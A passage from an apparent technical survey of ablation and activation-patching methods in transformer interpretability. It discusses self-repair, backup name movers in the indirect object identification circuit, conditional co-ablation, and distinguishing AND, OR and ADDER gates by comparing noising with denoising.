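| Heads removed | Number | Fall in margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
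| The IOI circuit | 26 | 4.75 | ±0.14 |
| All heads outside it | 118 | 1.44 | ±0.08 |
| All heads | 144 | 3.68 | ±0.15 |

If the two groups did not interact, removing all the heads would lower the margin by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual fall was 3.68, so the interaction is

3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51,

which Vaidyanathan and colleagues report as −2.52 because they worked with unrounded figures. Removing the outside heads after the circuit therefore changes the damage by 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08, which means that the margin goes up by 1.08. The pattern isn't just a product of averaging, since removing all 144 heads did less damage than removing the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Shi and colleagues had earlier found something similar with edges.

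The likely reason is that removing every head leaves the model with no information about the names, which is better than misleading information. Only heads move information between positions, so when they all carry signals from another prompt, nothing about the original names can reach the end of the text. The margin should then average about zero. That would put the intact margin at about 3.68, close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured. Removing the circuit alone lowers it by 4.75, to about −1.07, so the remaining heads must be pushing the output towards the wrong name.

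Therefore, if ablation does more damage than a complete loss of information would, that is a sign that the ablated network is still computing something. If IOI damage had levelled off at 3.68, lost information would have been enough to explain it.

The same cancellation can hide important components in a joint removal test. Suppose the discarded set contains one group that raises the margin by 1 and another that lowers it by 1. Removing both groups leaves the margin unchanged, but removing only the first lowers it by 1. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weight matrices into small parts, therefore argues that testing one joint ablation of all the unimportant parts is not enough. It weakens each of those parts by a different amount, anywhere from not at all to completely, and requires the output to stay the same.

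There are too many combinations to test them all, so the paper draws some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. A simpler version for a set of discarded heads is to remove random halves of the set as well as the whole set. Searching for the worst combination is a stricter test, but it may find combinations that do damage only because removing them creates strange activations.

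### A switch to another computation

An ablated network can fail one task completely and still perform a related one perfectly. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which the model has to continue the pattern in examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. Ablating a group of heads reduced accuracy on this task to 0% but raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. The heads were needed to add the extra one, but someone who looked only at the first score might conclude that they were needed for arithmetic.

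In the paper, the result was the same with zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement specific to each prompt. The agreement with zero ablation matters because the mean came from ordinary addition problems and could have introduced ordinary addition into the network, whereas zeros could not. The most direct way to check whether the model has switched to another rule is to list its wrong answers after ablation. If nearly all of them are the same kind of answer, it probably has.

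Overall accuracy can hide a switch. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) trained five small transformers to look up a value in a list of keys and values. The prompt shows the right key in format A and a substitute that the network must match to the right key in format B. Khemais then ablated components by editing their weights to remove the directions in which their signals differed between the two formats.

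In one network, removing a single head made the model treat every key as a substitute. It gave the corresponding wrong answer on 93% of format A prompts and the right answer on 96.3% of format B prompts. Removing both that head and the MLP in its layer made the model take every key literally, giving the wrong answer on 97.7% of format B prompts and the right answer on 99.7% of format A prompts. With equal numbers of each format, overall accuracy would be about 50% in both cases, so the MLP would seem to make no difference.

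Khemais calls this conditional collapse, because the network stops responding to the condition that should change its behaviour. Suppose a positive score selects one response and a negative score selects the other. Two prompts that need different responses score +5 and −3, and the removed components contribute +4 to the first score and −4 to the second. Removing them leaves both scores at +1, so the network gives both prompts the same response, which is wrong for one of them. In general, both scores end up at their original average if the removed contributions sum to zero across the pair and the rest of the network contributes equally to both scores.

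These conditions hold exactly only in theory, and the evidence is limited. Only one of the five networks showed both fixed responses. In two others, the best ablation produced one of them on 86–87% of prompts, and in the remaining two, no ablation produced either one on more than 49% of prompts. An approximate version of the conditions held for only 10% of the cases Khemais tested, although both scores fell on the predicted side in 44.5%.

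Patching and ablation can also give conflicting results for the same component. In another small network, replacing the first MLP's output with its output on the paired prompt changed the answer in 17 of 20 pairs (85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 97%). Ablating the weights that produce that output still left 57% of answers right.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly as long as a certain score is negative, and the score is −1. Three components each contribute −0.5 to the score, but would contribute +1 on the paired prompt. Patching one component raises the score by 1.5, to +0.5, which changes the answer. Ablating one raises it by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Ablating all three raises it to +0.5, so the group is jointly necessary although each member looks dispensable when ablated alone. Patching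 from a paired prompt is a form of resample ablation, so here too the result depends on the replacement value.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for the same effects in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model. He tested five IOI examples, each with its own circuit of six heads or MLPs. The table's second column gives the share of the difference between two opposite prompts that patching the circuit recovered. The third gives the share that remained after zeroing the circuit, where 0 is a full collapse. The last gives the gap between the effects of patching and ablation on one of the prompts.

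| Names | Recovered by patching | Left after ablation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.678 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.224 | 0.489 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.168 | 0.546 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.852 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.396 | 0.224 |

The Anna and Mike example is the most striking, because patching six components recovered the whole difference, while ablating them left 76% of it. But some gap is expected even without redundancy, because patching can move the score to the opposite answer, while removing the information should only move it to a neutral point. If both effects are measured as shares of the full difference, this alone would produce a gap of about 0.5. Khemais calls the results mixed. Five examples in one model are too few to show how common either effect is.

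### A short checklist

1. Keep the removed set fixed and repeat the test with at least two replacement values. If the results disagree, learn constants for the whole set together.
2. Measure the loss on ordinary text for the removed set and for every control.
3. Report how many of each control's components also belong to the set under test.
4. Remove the set on other tasks, and remove other tasks' circuits on this one.
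5. Record the wrong answers separately for each kind of prompt.
6. Work out what the score would be with no relevant information, and treat greater damage as a sign of another computation.
7. Remove random parts of the set as well as the whole.

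## Finding which components stand in for one another

Removing a discarded set of components together can show that the set matters without showing which members replace which. Researchers have looked for these replacements in four ways: removing a group they already suspect, testing all pairs, grouping components that activate together, and re-measuring every component after removing a known group. These methods differ in how many ablations they need and which groups they miss.

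### Self-repair

In self-repair, the rest of the network compensates for part of an ablation's effect. The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 were an early case. A year later, *The Hydra Effect* gave the phenomenon its best-known name. Gong and colleagues credit Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of self-repair in language models* (2024) with two mechanisms besides backup heads. One is normalisation, as in the earlier two-component example. The other is anti-erasure, in which later components that normally cancel some of a head's output cancel less of it once the head is ablated.

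In indirect object identification (IOI), a component that stops opposing the answer can matter as much as one that starts supporting it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the negative name mover 10.7 from the intact model raised the margin by 1.25, but removing it after the three name movers had been removed lowered the margin by 0.27. Its effect changed by 1.52, compared with a total of 1.06 for the eight documented backups, so a list of backups can leave out a large part of the repair.

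### Knockouts guided by function

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers, a group whose shared function they had already worked out. They kept a head if its direct effect on the margin was at least 2% after the knockout. Some S-inhibition heads also had a positive effect at this point, but Wang and colleagues had already labeled them.

This search takes little compute, since it needs only one joint ablation and one new measurement for each remaining head. But it depends on guessing correctly which heads to remove together, and nobody will remove a group whose function they have not recognised. The threshold also applies to a head's effect after the ablation, so a head that contributed just as much before can be mistaken for a backup.

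### Testing every pair

Researchers can test all pairs of components without first guessing what each one does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. The score was the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the others. Counting MLPs from zero, removing MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This interaction suggests that the two MLPs partly replace each other. These figures come from mean ablation, and with resampling ablation the interaction was 0.194.

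Pairs of heads are also affordable. Gong and colleagues report times for one graphics processor that work out at about 0.02 seconds per ablation of GPT-2 small on 48 prompts. At that speed, testing every set of heads of a given size would take:

| Heads in each set | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.4 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 4 days |
| 5 | 481,008,528 | 16 weeks |

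At the speed reported for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, testing all pairs of heads would take about 26 hours and testing all triples about a year. Searching all pairs is therefore realistic even in a fairly large model, but searching all triples of heads or all pairs of neurons is not. False positives are also a bigger problem than with single heads. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, testing every pair at the 5% level would flag about 515 pairs even if no heads interacted.

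### Grouping heads that fire together

Another approach is to group the heads that are active on the same prompts in the intact model, then ablate only those groups. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) did this in three models with about a billion active parameters each. On each of 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token and marked it as above or below that head's median. A statistical model then predicted each head's mark from the marks of all the other heads, which gave a link strength for each pair of heads. Clustering the heads by link strength produced the groups.

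Heads can fire together without working together. They may respond to the same earlier signal or all add a bias that later components cancel. Xu therefore zeroed each candidate group and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. Groups from the two ordinary transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, passed this test on both artificial prompts and natural text. The third model, OLMoE, sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Its clusters matched known head types about three standard deviations better than chance, but zeroing the chosen group improved the model's predictions.

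The example Xu calls the cleanest is a group of five first-layer heads in OLMo 1B, tested on an artificial copying task. Removing them raised the loss by 1.85, while removing random sets of heads from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the intact model was right on only 1% of the prompts, so there was very little behaviour to destroy. Xu also used known head types to choose the number of clusters and the group to test, so the search depended partly on prior labels.

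Even a convincing result would not show that the heads in a group can replace one another, because heads that work in series may also fire together. Conversely, heads with interchangeable effects on the answer can respond to different prompts, and the search would probably put those heads in different groups.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from a known group and look for components that matter more once it is gone. They call this conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. It works as follows:

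1. Choose a primary set S, such as the three name movers.
2. Run the intact model and record its logits, z(∅).
3. Ablate each candidate u alone and record the logits, z(u).
4. Ablate all of S together and record z(S).
5. Ablate S and u together, for each u, and record z(S ∪ {u}).
6. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

The growth score is

g(u) = E(z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})) − E(z(∅) − z(u)),

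where E measures the size of a change in the logits. If the change for token i is vᵢ and the intact model gives that token a probability of pᵢ, then

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ,

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the changes, weighted by probability. Changes to likely tokens count most, while adding the same number to every logit counts for nothing because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score doesn't use the right answer, so it works on unlabelled prompts. With 141 candidates, it takes 2 × 141 + 1 = 283 ablations.

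Gong and colleagues support the method with two propositions. The first is that information about single components in the intact model may not be enough to find a backup. The proof is the example from the first section, in which the dormant backup b and the irrelevant component n look identical in the intact model, yet

E(z(S) − z(S ∪ {b})) > 0 and E(z(S) − z(S ∪ {n})) = 0.

The growth score therefore separates them: g(b) is positive and g(n) is zero.

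The second proposition says exactly what changes when S is gone. In terms of damage, it reads

d(S ∪ {u}) − d(S) − d(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), over all non-empty subsets R of S.

The left side is the growth in u's effect. The right side adds up every interaction between u and one or more members of S. For example, if S contains only a and b, the sum is I(a, u) + I(b, u) + I(a, b, u). Conditioning on S captures interactions of every order without measuring them separately, but they can cancel in the total. Gong and colleagues prove the same identity for the logits. Their score g(u) compares the sizes of two logit changes, so it is not the sum of the interactions.

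### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on the name movers and the eight documented backups. Removing all eleven heads together reduced the margin by 1.30, which is almost twice the sum of their individual effects but only about half of the original 2.57. The model still chose the right name on 71% of prompts. The eleven heads are therefore not a jointly necessary set in the strict sense, because removing them weakens the behaviour without destroying it.

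Gong and colleagues evaluated each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking has an average AUC of 0.5. They calculated three kinds of score before and after removing the name movers, and the change between the two.

| Score for each head | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
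| Gradient estimate with Kramár and colleagues' correction for cancelling effects | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

The last figure is for CoAx. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since gradients do nearly as well as ablation when used to make the same comparison. The simple gradient version needs only two forward and two backward passes, so it is a sensible first screen for a large model. Interactions above second order seem to matter little here. A version that added up only the pairwise interactions between each candidate and the name movers scored 0.927, though it required 567 ablations.

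The comparison with 0.665 understates how useful information from the intact model is. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the indirect object scored 0.96 without any ablation, although it relies on knowing what name movers do. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93. Some of that 0.93 came from depth, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers, the output-size ranking scored 0.776 and CoAx scored 0.909. Neither ranking's result contradicts the first proposition, which covers only scores based on activity, gradients and single effects for one component at a time.

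Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, and the top twenty contained six of the eight. Dividing the effect after removal by the effect before it, instead of subtracting, put all eight in the top twenty and raised the AUC to 0.984. Gong and colleagues keep subtraction as the default, partly because the ratio is unstable when the original effect is close to zero.

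The labels came from removing the name movers, which could favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone, using heads that attend to names and copy them but contribute little. This set had five heads, three of them documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on it, and single ablation scored 0.444.

### Is the result specific to the name movers?

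Removing any important heads might make later ones look more important. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the name movers in depth, the damage caused by removing them, and the size of the resulting logit shift. Using each of the 16 closest matches as S gave an average AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

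S can be incomplete without much harm. One name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94. Including irrelevant heads was worse. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Starting with a few components whose role is well established is probably safer than starting with a long list.

Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues held its scale at the intact values, the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept most of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had added background growth that made the backups harder to pick out.

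To test whether the backups' response matters, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing prevents the backups from compensating but preserves their ordinary contribution. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing CoAx's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets, though the random results varied widely.

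A large effect from freezing heads does not show that they are backups. The eight heads that ranked highest on the corrected gradient estimate in the intact model included no documented backups, but freezing them reduced the margin by 1.36. Freezing the heads whose output sizes best tracked those of the name movers reduced it by 1.97. Gong and colleagues therefore also removed each set together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 for CoAx's choices and 1.24 for random heads, so the match was better than chance but far from close. CoAx's advantage was clearer on the full output distribution, where the KL divergence was 0.17 for its choices and 0.47 for random heads.

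### Tests on other models

No other model has documented backups to check against, so Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads in each of eight models as S and used each method to choose ten more heads to remove with them. The table gives the drop in log-probability on repeated text as a multiple of the drop from removing ten random heads, averaged first within model families and then across them. The last column leaves out Qwen2.5-7B, where CoAx scored 22.46.

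| How the ten extra heads were chosen | All six families | Without Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 6.70 | 3.55 |
| Gradient estimate | 6.59 | 3.43 |
| Corrected gradient estimate | 6.86 | 3.76 |
| Single ablation | 4.20 | 4.41 |
| Next-strongest induction heads | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| Heads that fire with the induction heads | 2.63 | 2.86 |

CoAx beat random heads in all eight models, but the corrected gradient estimate, which doesn't use S, did slightly better on average. With Qwen excluded, single ablation did best, largely because of one very high score in GPT-Neo. The test also measures total damage, so a method can score well by finding important heads that aren't backups. The results therefore show that CoAx selects heads that matter in other models, but not that it finds replacements there better than simpler methods do.

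In a second, more direct test of repair on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed a primary set, froze each remaining head in turn, and compared the resulting loss with that head's CoAx score. They used four primary sets with three prompt templates each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The scores therefore contain some information about repair but are poor at ranking individual heads.

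### Do the backup name movers back anything up?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of the eight documented backups, before and after removing the name movers. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names. The table gives the fall in margin from removing each head, so a negative number means the margin rose.

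| Head | Behaviour | Name movers present | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
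| 11.2 | Favours the subject | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the subject and writes against it | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly change. Heads 11.2 and 10.2, which behave differently, account for about 80% of the total growth. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that spare name movers become active when the main ones fail.

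Gong and colleagues used zeros as replacement values and Wang and colleagues used means, but that probably doesn't explain the difference. Gong and colleagues also tried means, resampled values and random values with a matching mean and spread, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. However, they drew the resampled values from ordinary IOI prompts, which keep the information that a name repeats. Nobody has reported their ranking with the three-name prompts that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used, so the choice of replacement prompt could still explain part of the difference.

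The choice of measure probably explains more. Wang and colleagues selected the backups by their direct effect on the logits, which excludes anything that passes through later heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect. Suppose head 10.10 adds more to the correct name's logit once the name movers are removed, but later heads compensate when 10.10 is removed too. Its direct effect then grows while its total effect stays the same.

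The averages in Gong and colleagues fit this account. When they removed the name movers, the total direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, but the damage from removing the backups one at a time rose only from 0.046 to 0.102 per head, or by about 0.45 in total. Other heads seem to compensate for much of what each backup adds. A group of backups can therefore matter more than the growth of its individual members suggests, so testing backups one at a time has the same problem as testing the original components that way.

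CoAx measures effects on all the logits, and the difference between the two names accounted for less than 1% of the measured effect of each backup. It also ranks heads by how much the size of their effect grows, regardless of direction. Head 11.2 goes from lowering the margin by 0.359 to raising it by 0.237, which is the largest improvement in the table, but the size of its effect on the margin shrinks. A ranking by size could therefore put a source of repair near the bottom, and a high rank doesn't guarantee that a head helps preserve the right answer.

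The group result and the results for single heads can both be correct. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together does far more damage than their individual effects predict, but this doesn't make every head on the list a backup. To determine whether 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 are backups, someone would have to measure their direct and total effects on the same prompts, before and after removing the name movers, with each kind of replacement. Until then, an AUC based on the eight labels partly measures agreement with a list that may be wrong.

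The choice of S may also matter for individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of 10.10 grows by 0.050 when they remove only name mover 9.9, but doesn't grow when they remove all three. The second proposition allows this kind of cancellation, and testing parts of S separately can reveal it.

### Choosing S when the group is a quorum

The quorum of four out of eight shows how much conditioning depends on S. A search over all pairs misses it. Conditioning also misses it if S contains only one, two or three members, because removing one more still leaves at least four, and no candidate's effect grows. If S contains exactly four, removing any of the others destroys the behaviour, so all four show a growth of 1. If S contains five or more, the behaviour has already gone, so removing another member has no effect.

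The second proposition gives the same answer. With five members in S, a sixth member u belongs to five interactions of order five with members of S, each worth +1, and one interaction of order six, worth −5. These add up to zero, so removing too many components can hide a group as completely as removing too few.

The table compares the searches on the structures described earlier. The ablation counts are for the heads of GPT-2 small and exclude random controls.

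| Search | Ablations | OR of two | Sum of fifty parts | Quorum of four out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout of a suspected group | 1 per group | Found if the group includes both | Damage grows with the number included | Found if the group includes at least five |
| All pairs | 10,440, including single heads | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Grouping by activity, then ablating | 1 per group | Found if both fire together | Damage grows with the number grouped | Found if at least five fire together |
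| CoAx with three heads in S | 283 | Found if S includes exactly one | Missed | Missed |

CoAx misses the quorum in the last row because three heads are too few. It misses the sum whatever the size of S because additive parts do not interact. Guessing a suitable S for the quorum is impractical, since only 70 of the 17 million sets of four heads in GPT-2 small would consist entirely of members.

Joint removal can find such a set S. An experimenter takes a discarded set whose removal destroys the behaviour, puts its components in random order, and looks for the point in that order where removing all the components so far first breaks the behaviour. Binary search finds this point among 100 components in about seven joint ablations. The components before the one that breaks the behaviour include exactly four members of the quorum, so they can serve as S. Re-measuring the remaining components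 then reveals the other four members. New random orders reveal different members, so eight orders will probably find them all, as in the earlier pruning example.

The same procedure works for an OR, or for a quorum of any size, because removing components until just before the behaviour breaks always leaves no spare members. It assumes that removing more components never restores the behaviour, which is false in the full IOI circuit. It also assumes that the break is sharp. If the margin falls gradually, it is reasonable to try several values of S along the decline and keep the components whose growth recurs in different random orders.

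## Comparing removal with restoration to tell AND from OR

Every search in the previous section removes components from a working model. Restoring components one at a time, as in the earlier toy examples, gives a second test. A component that matters in only one of the two tests probably belongs to a group, and the test in which it matters suggests whether the group is AND-like or OR-like. The comparison takes two measurements per component, so GPT-2 small's 144 heads need 288 patched runs, far fewer than testing every pair.

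### Noising and denoising

Both tests use a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted copy of it. Noising, the form of resample ablation introduced earlier, tests whether a component is necessary when everything else works. Denoising does the reverse, putting the component's clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

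Suppose the score is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and only components a and b matter.

| Structure | Noise a | Noise both | Denoise a | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Sum of two halves | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 1 |

Noising component a leaves b at its clean value, so the behavior breaks if it needs both components (AND) but survives if either is enough (OR). Denoising a leaves b at its corrupted value, so the behavior recovers under OR but not under AND.

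Heimersheim and Nanda pointed this out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They link AND structures to components in series and OR structures to components in parallel, such as backup heads.

Denoising can make a late component look sufficient even though it depends on several earlier ones, as another of their examples shows. An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the output of the earlier components.

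Denoising can also produce false positives. On the corrupted prompt, the model often gives the wrong answer a higher score than the right one, so a patch that merely disrupts the model can lower the wrong answer's score. The margin then rises as if the patch had restored the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues use the two tests to sort a circuit's edges. They consider a receiver, which is a component with two or more others (its senders) feeding into it, and define three kinds of gate:

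- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are active.
- In an OR gate, it has its full effect as long as at least one sender is active.
- In an ADDER gate, its effect grows with the number of active senders.

In their preprint, Chen and colleagues conclude that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

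The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. Completeness here means how much removing the circuit damages the full model. The smallest circuit with the best completeness contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, because removing one edge is enough to disable an AND gate.

Their toy circuit has one gate of each kind. B₁ is the AND of A₁ and A₂, B₂ is the OR of A₃ and A₄, and C is the sum of B₁ and B₂. Only C feeds the output. If the score equals C, it is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

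| Edges | Fall when noising one | Rise when denoising one | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ → B₁, A₂ → B₁ | 1 | 0 | AND |
| A₃ → B₂, A₄ → B₂ | 0 | 1 | OR |
| B₁ → C, B₂ → C | 1 | 1 | ADDER |

The labels follow Chen and colleagues' rule. An edge is AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

The smallest faithful circuit has five of the six edges, as the second corollary implies. The smallest complete circuit has only two, not the five that the corollary implies, because removing just the two edges into C reduces the score to 0. The preprint's analysis assumes that every receiver feeds the output directly, which B₁ and B₂ do not. The completeness result therefore applies to each gate separately but can fail when one gate feeds another.

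### How the rule can mislabel edges

The sorting rule compares two lists of edges, so the labels depend on the threshold used for each list. Suppose an additive edge changes the score by 0.1 whether it is noised or denoised. If the threshold is 0.05 for noising and 0.2 for denoising, the edge appears only in the noising circuit, and the rule classifies it as an AND edge. If the thresholds were swapped, the rule would classify the same edge as an OR edge.

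Chen and colleagues call this misalignment. To detect it among edges labeled AND, they remove one edge and then a second with the same receiver. In a real AND gate, the second removal should change nothing, so a further change suggests that some of the edges are ADDER edges. They compared a 100-edge noising circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Many ADDER edges were mislabeled as AND when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and as OR when it was much larger. They therefore use circuits of roughly equal size.

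Under the rule, the noising circuit consists of AND and ADDER edges, and the denoising circuit consists of OR and ADDER edges. Because both circuits contain the same ADDER edges, making them the same size forces the numbers of AND and OR edges to be equal, even if the model actually has more of one than the other.

The rule also works poorly with greedy search. ACDC with noising keeps only one edge of a two-edge OR, while ACDC with denoising keeps both. The edge that noising keeps is in both circuits, so the rule labels it ADDER and labels only the other edge OR. A two-edge AND is mislabeled in the same way, because greedy denoising keeps only one of its edges. Learned masks have this problem too, since they also keep only one edge of a redundant pair. Testing each edge separately, with no earlier deletions in place, avoids the problem.

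The rule can also mislabel partially redundant components. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually make up for only part of a loss, citing about 70% from *The Hydra Effect*. A component that raises the margin by 1 when restored might then lower it by only 0.3 when removed. With a threshold of 0.2 in both directions, the rule would label it ADDER even though most of its effect is redundant. The sizes of the two effects are more informative than whether each one passes a threshold.

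### Tests on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. They used three tasks: IOI, completing a year with a later one, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with the subject, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". For each method, they compared noising, denoising and a combined version at circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Combined ACDC adds the changes in KL divergence from the two directions and deletes an edge if the total is below τ. Combined EAP adds the two gradient estimates, and combined Edge Pruning averages two masks.

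To check the labels, they ablated one or both edges of a gate. The table shows the remaining effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, for three example gates.

| Edges left | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 or 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers fit the definitions closely, but the check is not fully independent, because an edge gets the AND label by mattering under noising and not under denoising.

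The combined circuits were more complete. Removing them from the model did more damage than removing noising circuits with the same number of edges, especially for EAP. In a separate comparison over five runs, removing a combined circuit gave an average divergence of 1.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for circuits from the three noising methods. Wang and colleagues' original incompleteness score, where lower is better, was 0.3 for the combined circuit and 1.2 to 1.6 for the others, based on 30 random subsets of each circuit.

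Faithfulness improved less. Chen and colleagues report that the combined circuits were more faithful than the denoising circuits in every case. Compared with the noising circuits, they were clearly more faithful for EAP but about the same for ACDC and Edge Pruning. This fits the theory, since EAP with noising misses an OR gate entirely, whereas ACDC and Edge Pruning keep one of its edges. Someone who only wants a small circuit that works therefore gains little from the combined version of ACDC or Edge Pruning.

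The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On IOI with 5,000 edges, the average number of edges that differed between two circuits fell by 127 for ACDC, 14.5 for EAP and 510 for Edge Pruning. Two circuits of that size could differ by up to 10,000 edges, so even the largest drop is about 5% of the maximum. For Edge Pruning, averaging two masks might reduce random variation even if both came from noising, so the average of two noising masks would be a fairer baseline.

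Chen and colleagues also found that AND gates in the IOI circuit mostly combine heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needs input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates span more layers, often include MLPs, and have the largest effect on the output. AND and OR gates have similar, smaller effects.

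The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three, EAP found few OR edges, and Edge Pruning found few AND or OR edges. These counts are therefore weak evidence of how common each structure is in GPT-2 small.

### Measuring the gap between the two tests

Vaidyanathan and colleagues keep the sizes of the two effects and study the difference between them. They use causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of prompt, and the intermediate variable is a component's output.

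Let Y(r, m) be the score when the component's output is m and everything that bypasses it has the value r. For a head, the bypass consists of the residual stream entering its layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. If r and m are the clean values and r′ and m′ the corrupted ones, then

noising effect = Y(r, m) − Y(r, m′),

denoising effect = Y(r′, m) − Y(r′, m′).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the first the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the second the pure indirect effect (PIE). The names can be confusing, because Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what they call the PIE. The difference is an interaction term:

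INT = NIE − PIE = Y(r, m) − Y(r, m′) − Y(r′, m) + Y(r′, m′).

INT is 1 − 0 = +1 for either member of an AND of two, 0 − 1 = −1 for either member of an OR, and 0 for additive components. I(a, b) has the opposite signs for AND and OR.

Conditional co-ablation measures a component's effect after removing a chosen set of other components. Denoising can also be seen as an extreme form of this, in which everything that bypasses the component is corrupted.

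### When noising and denoising agree

Let Ψ be the function by which the rest of the network maps the residual stream to a score. Changing the prompt moves the component's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. Applying neither change, either one alone, or both to the corrupted run gives the four runs in the formula for INT. They form the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B.

Noising and denoising measure the change in score along two opposite sides of this parallelogram. If Ψ is linear there, the two changes are equal and INT is zero. If Ψ curves, they can differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

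|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖,

where the first two factors are the lengths of the changes and the last is the greatest curvature of Ψ anywhere on the parallelogram. The bound requires Ψ to be smooth, which holds for the usual transformer operations but not for the sharp corner of a ReLU.

The earlier normalisation example shows the effect of curvature. When the rest of the stream has length 1, noising one of the two components lowers the score by 0.08, but denoising one raises it by 0.89, so INT is about −0.82. When the rest of the stream has length 20, both effects are about 0.10 and INT is −0.003. The components change the stream by the same amount in both cases, but normalisation is much closer to linear in the second.

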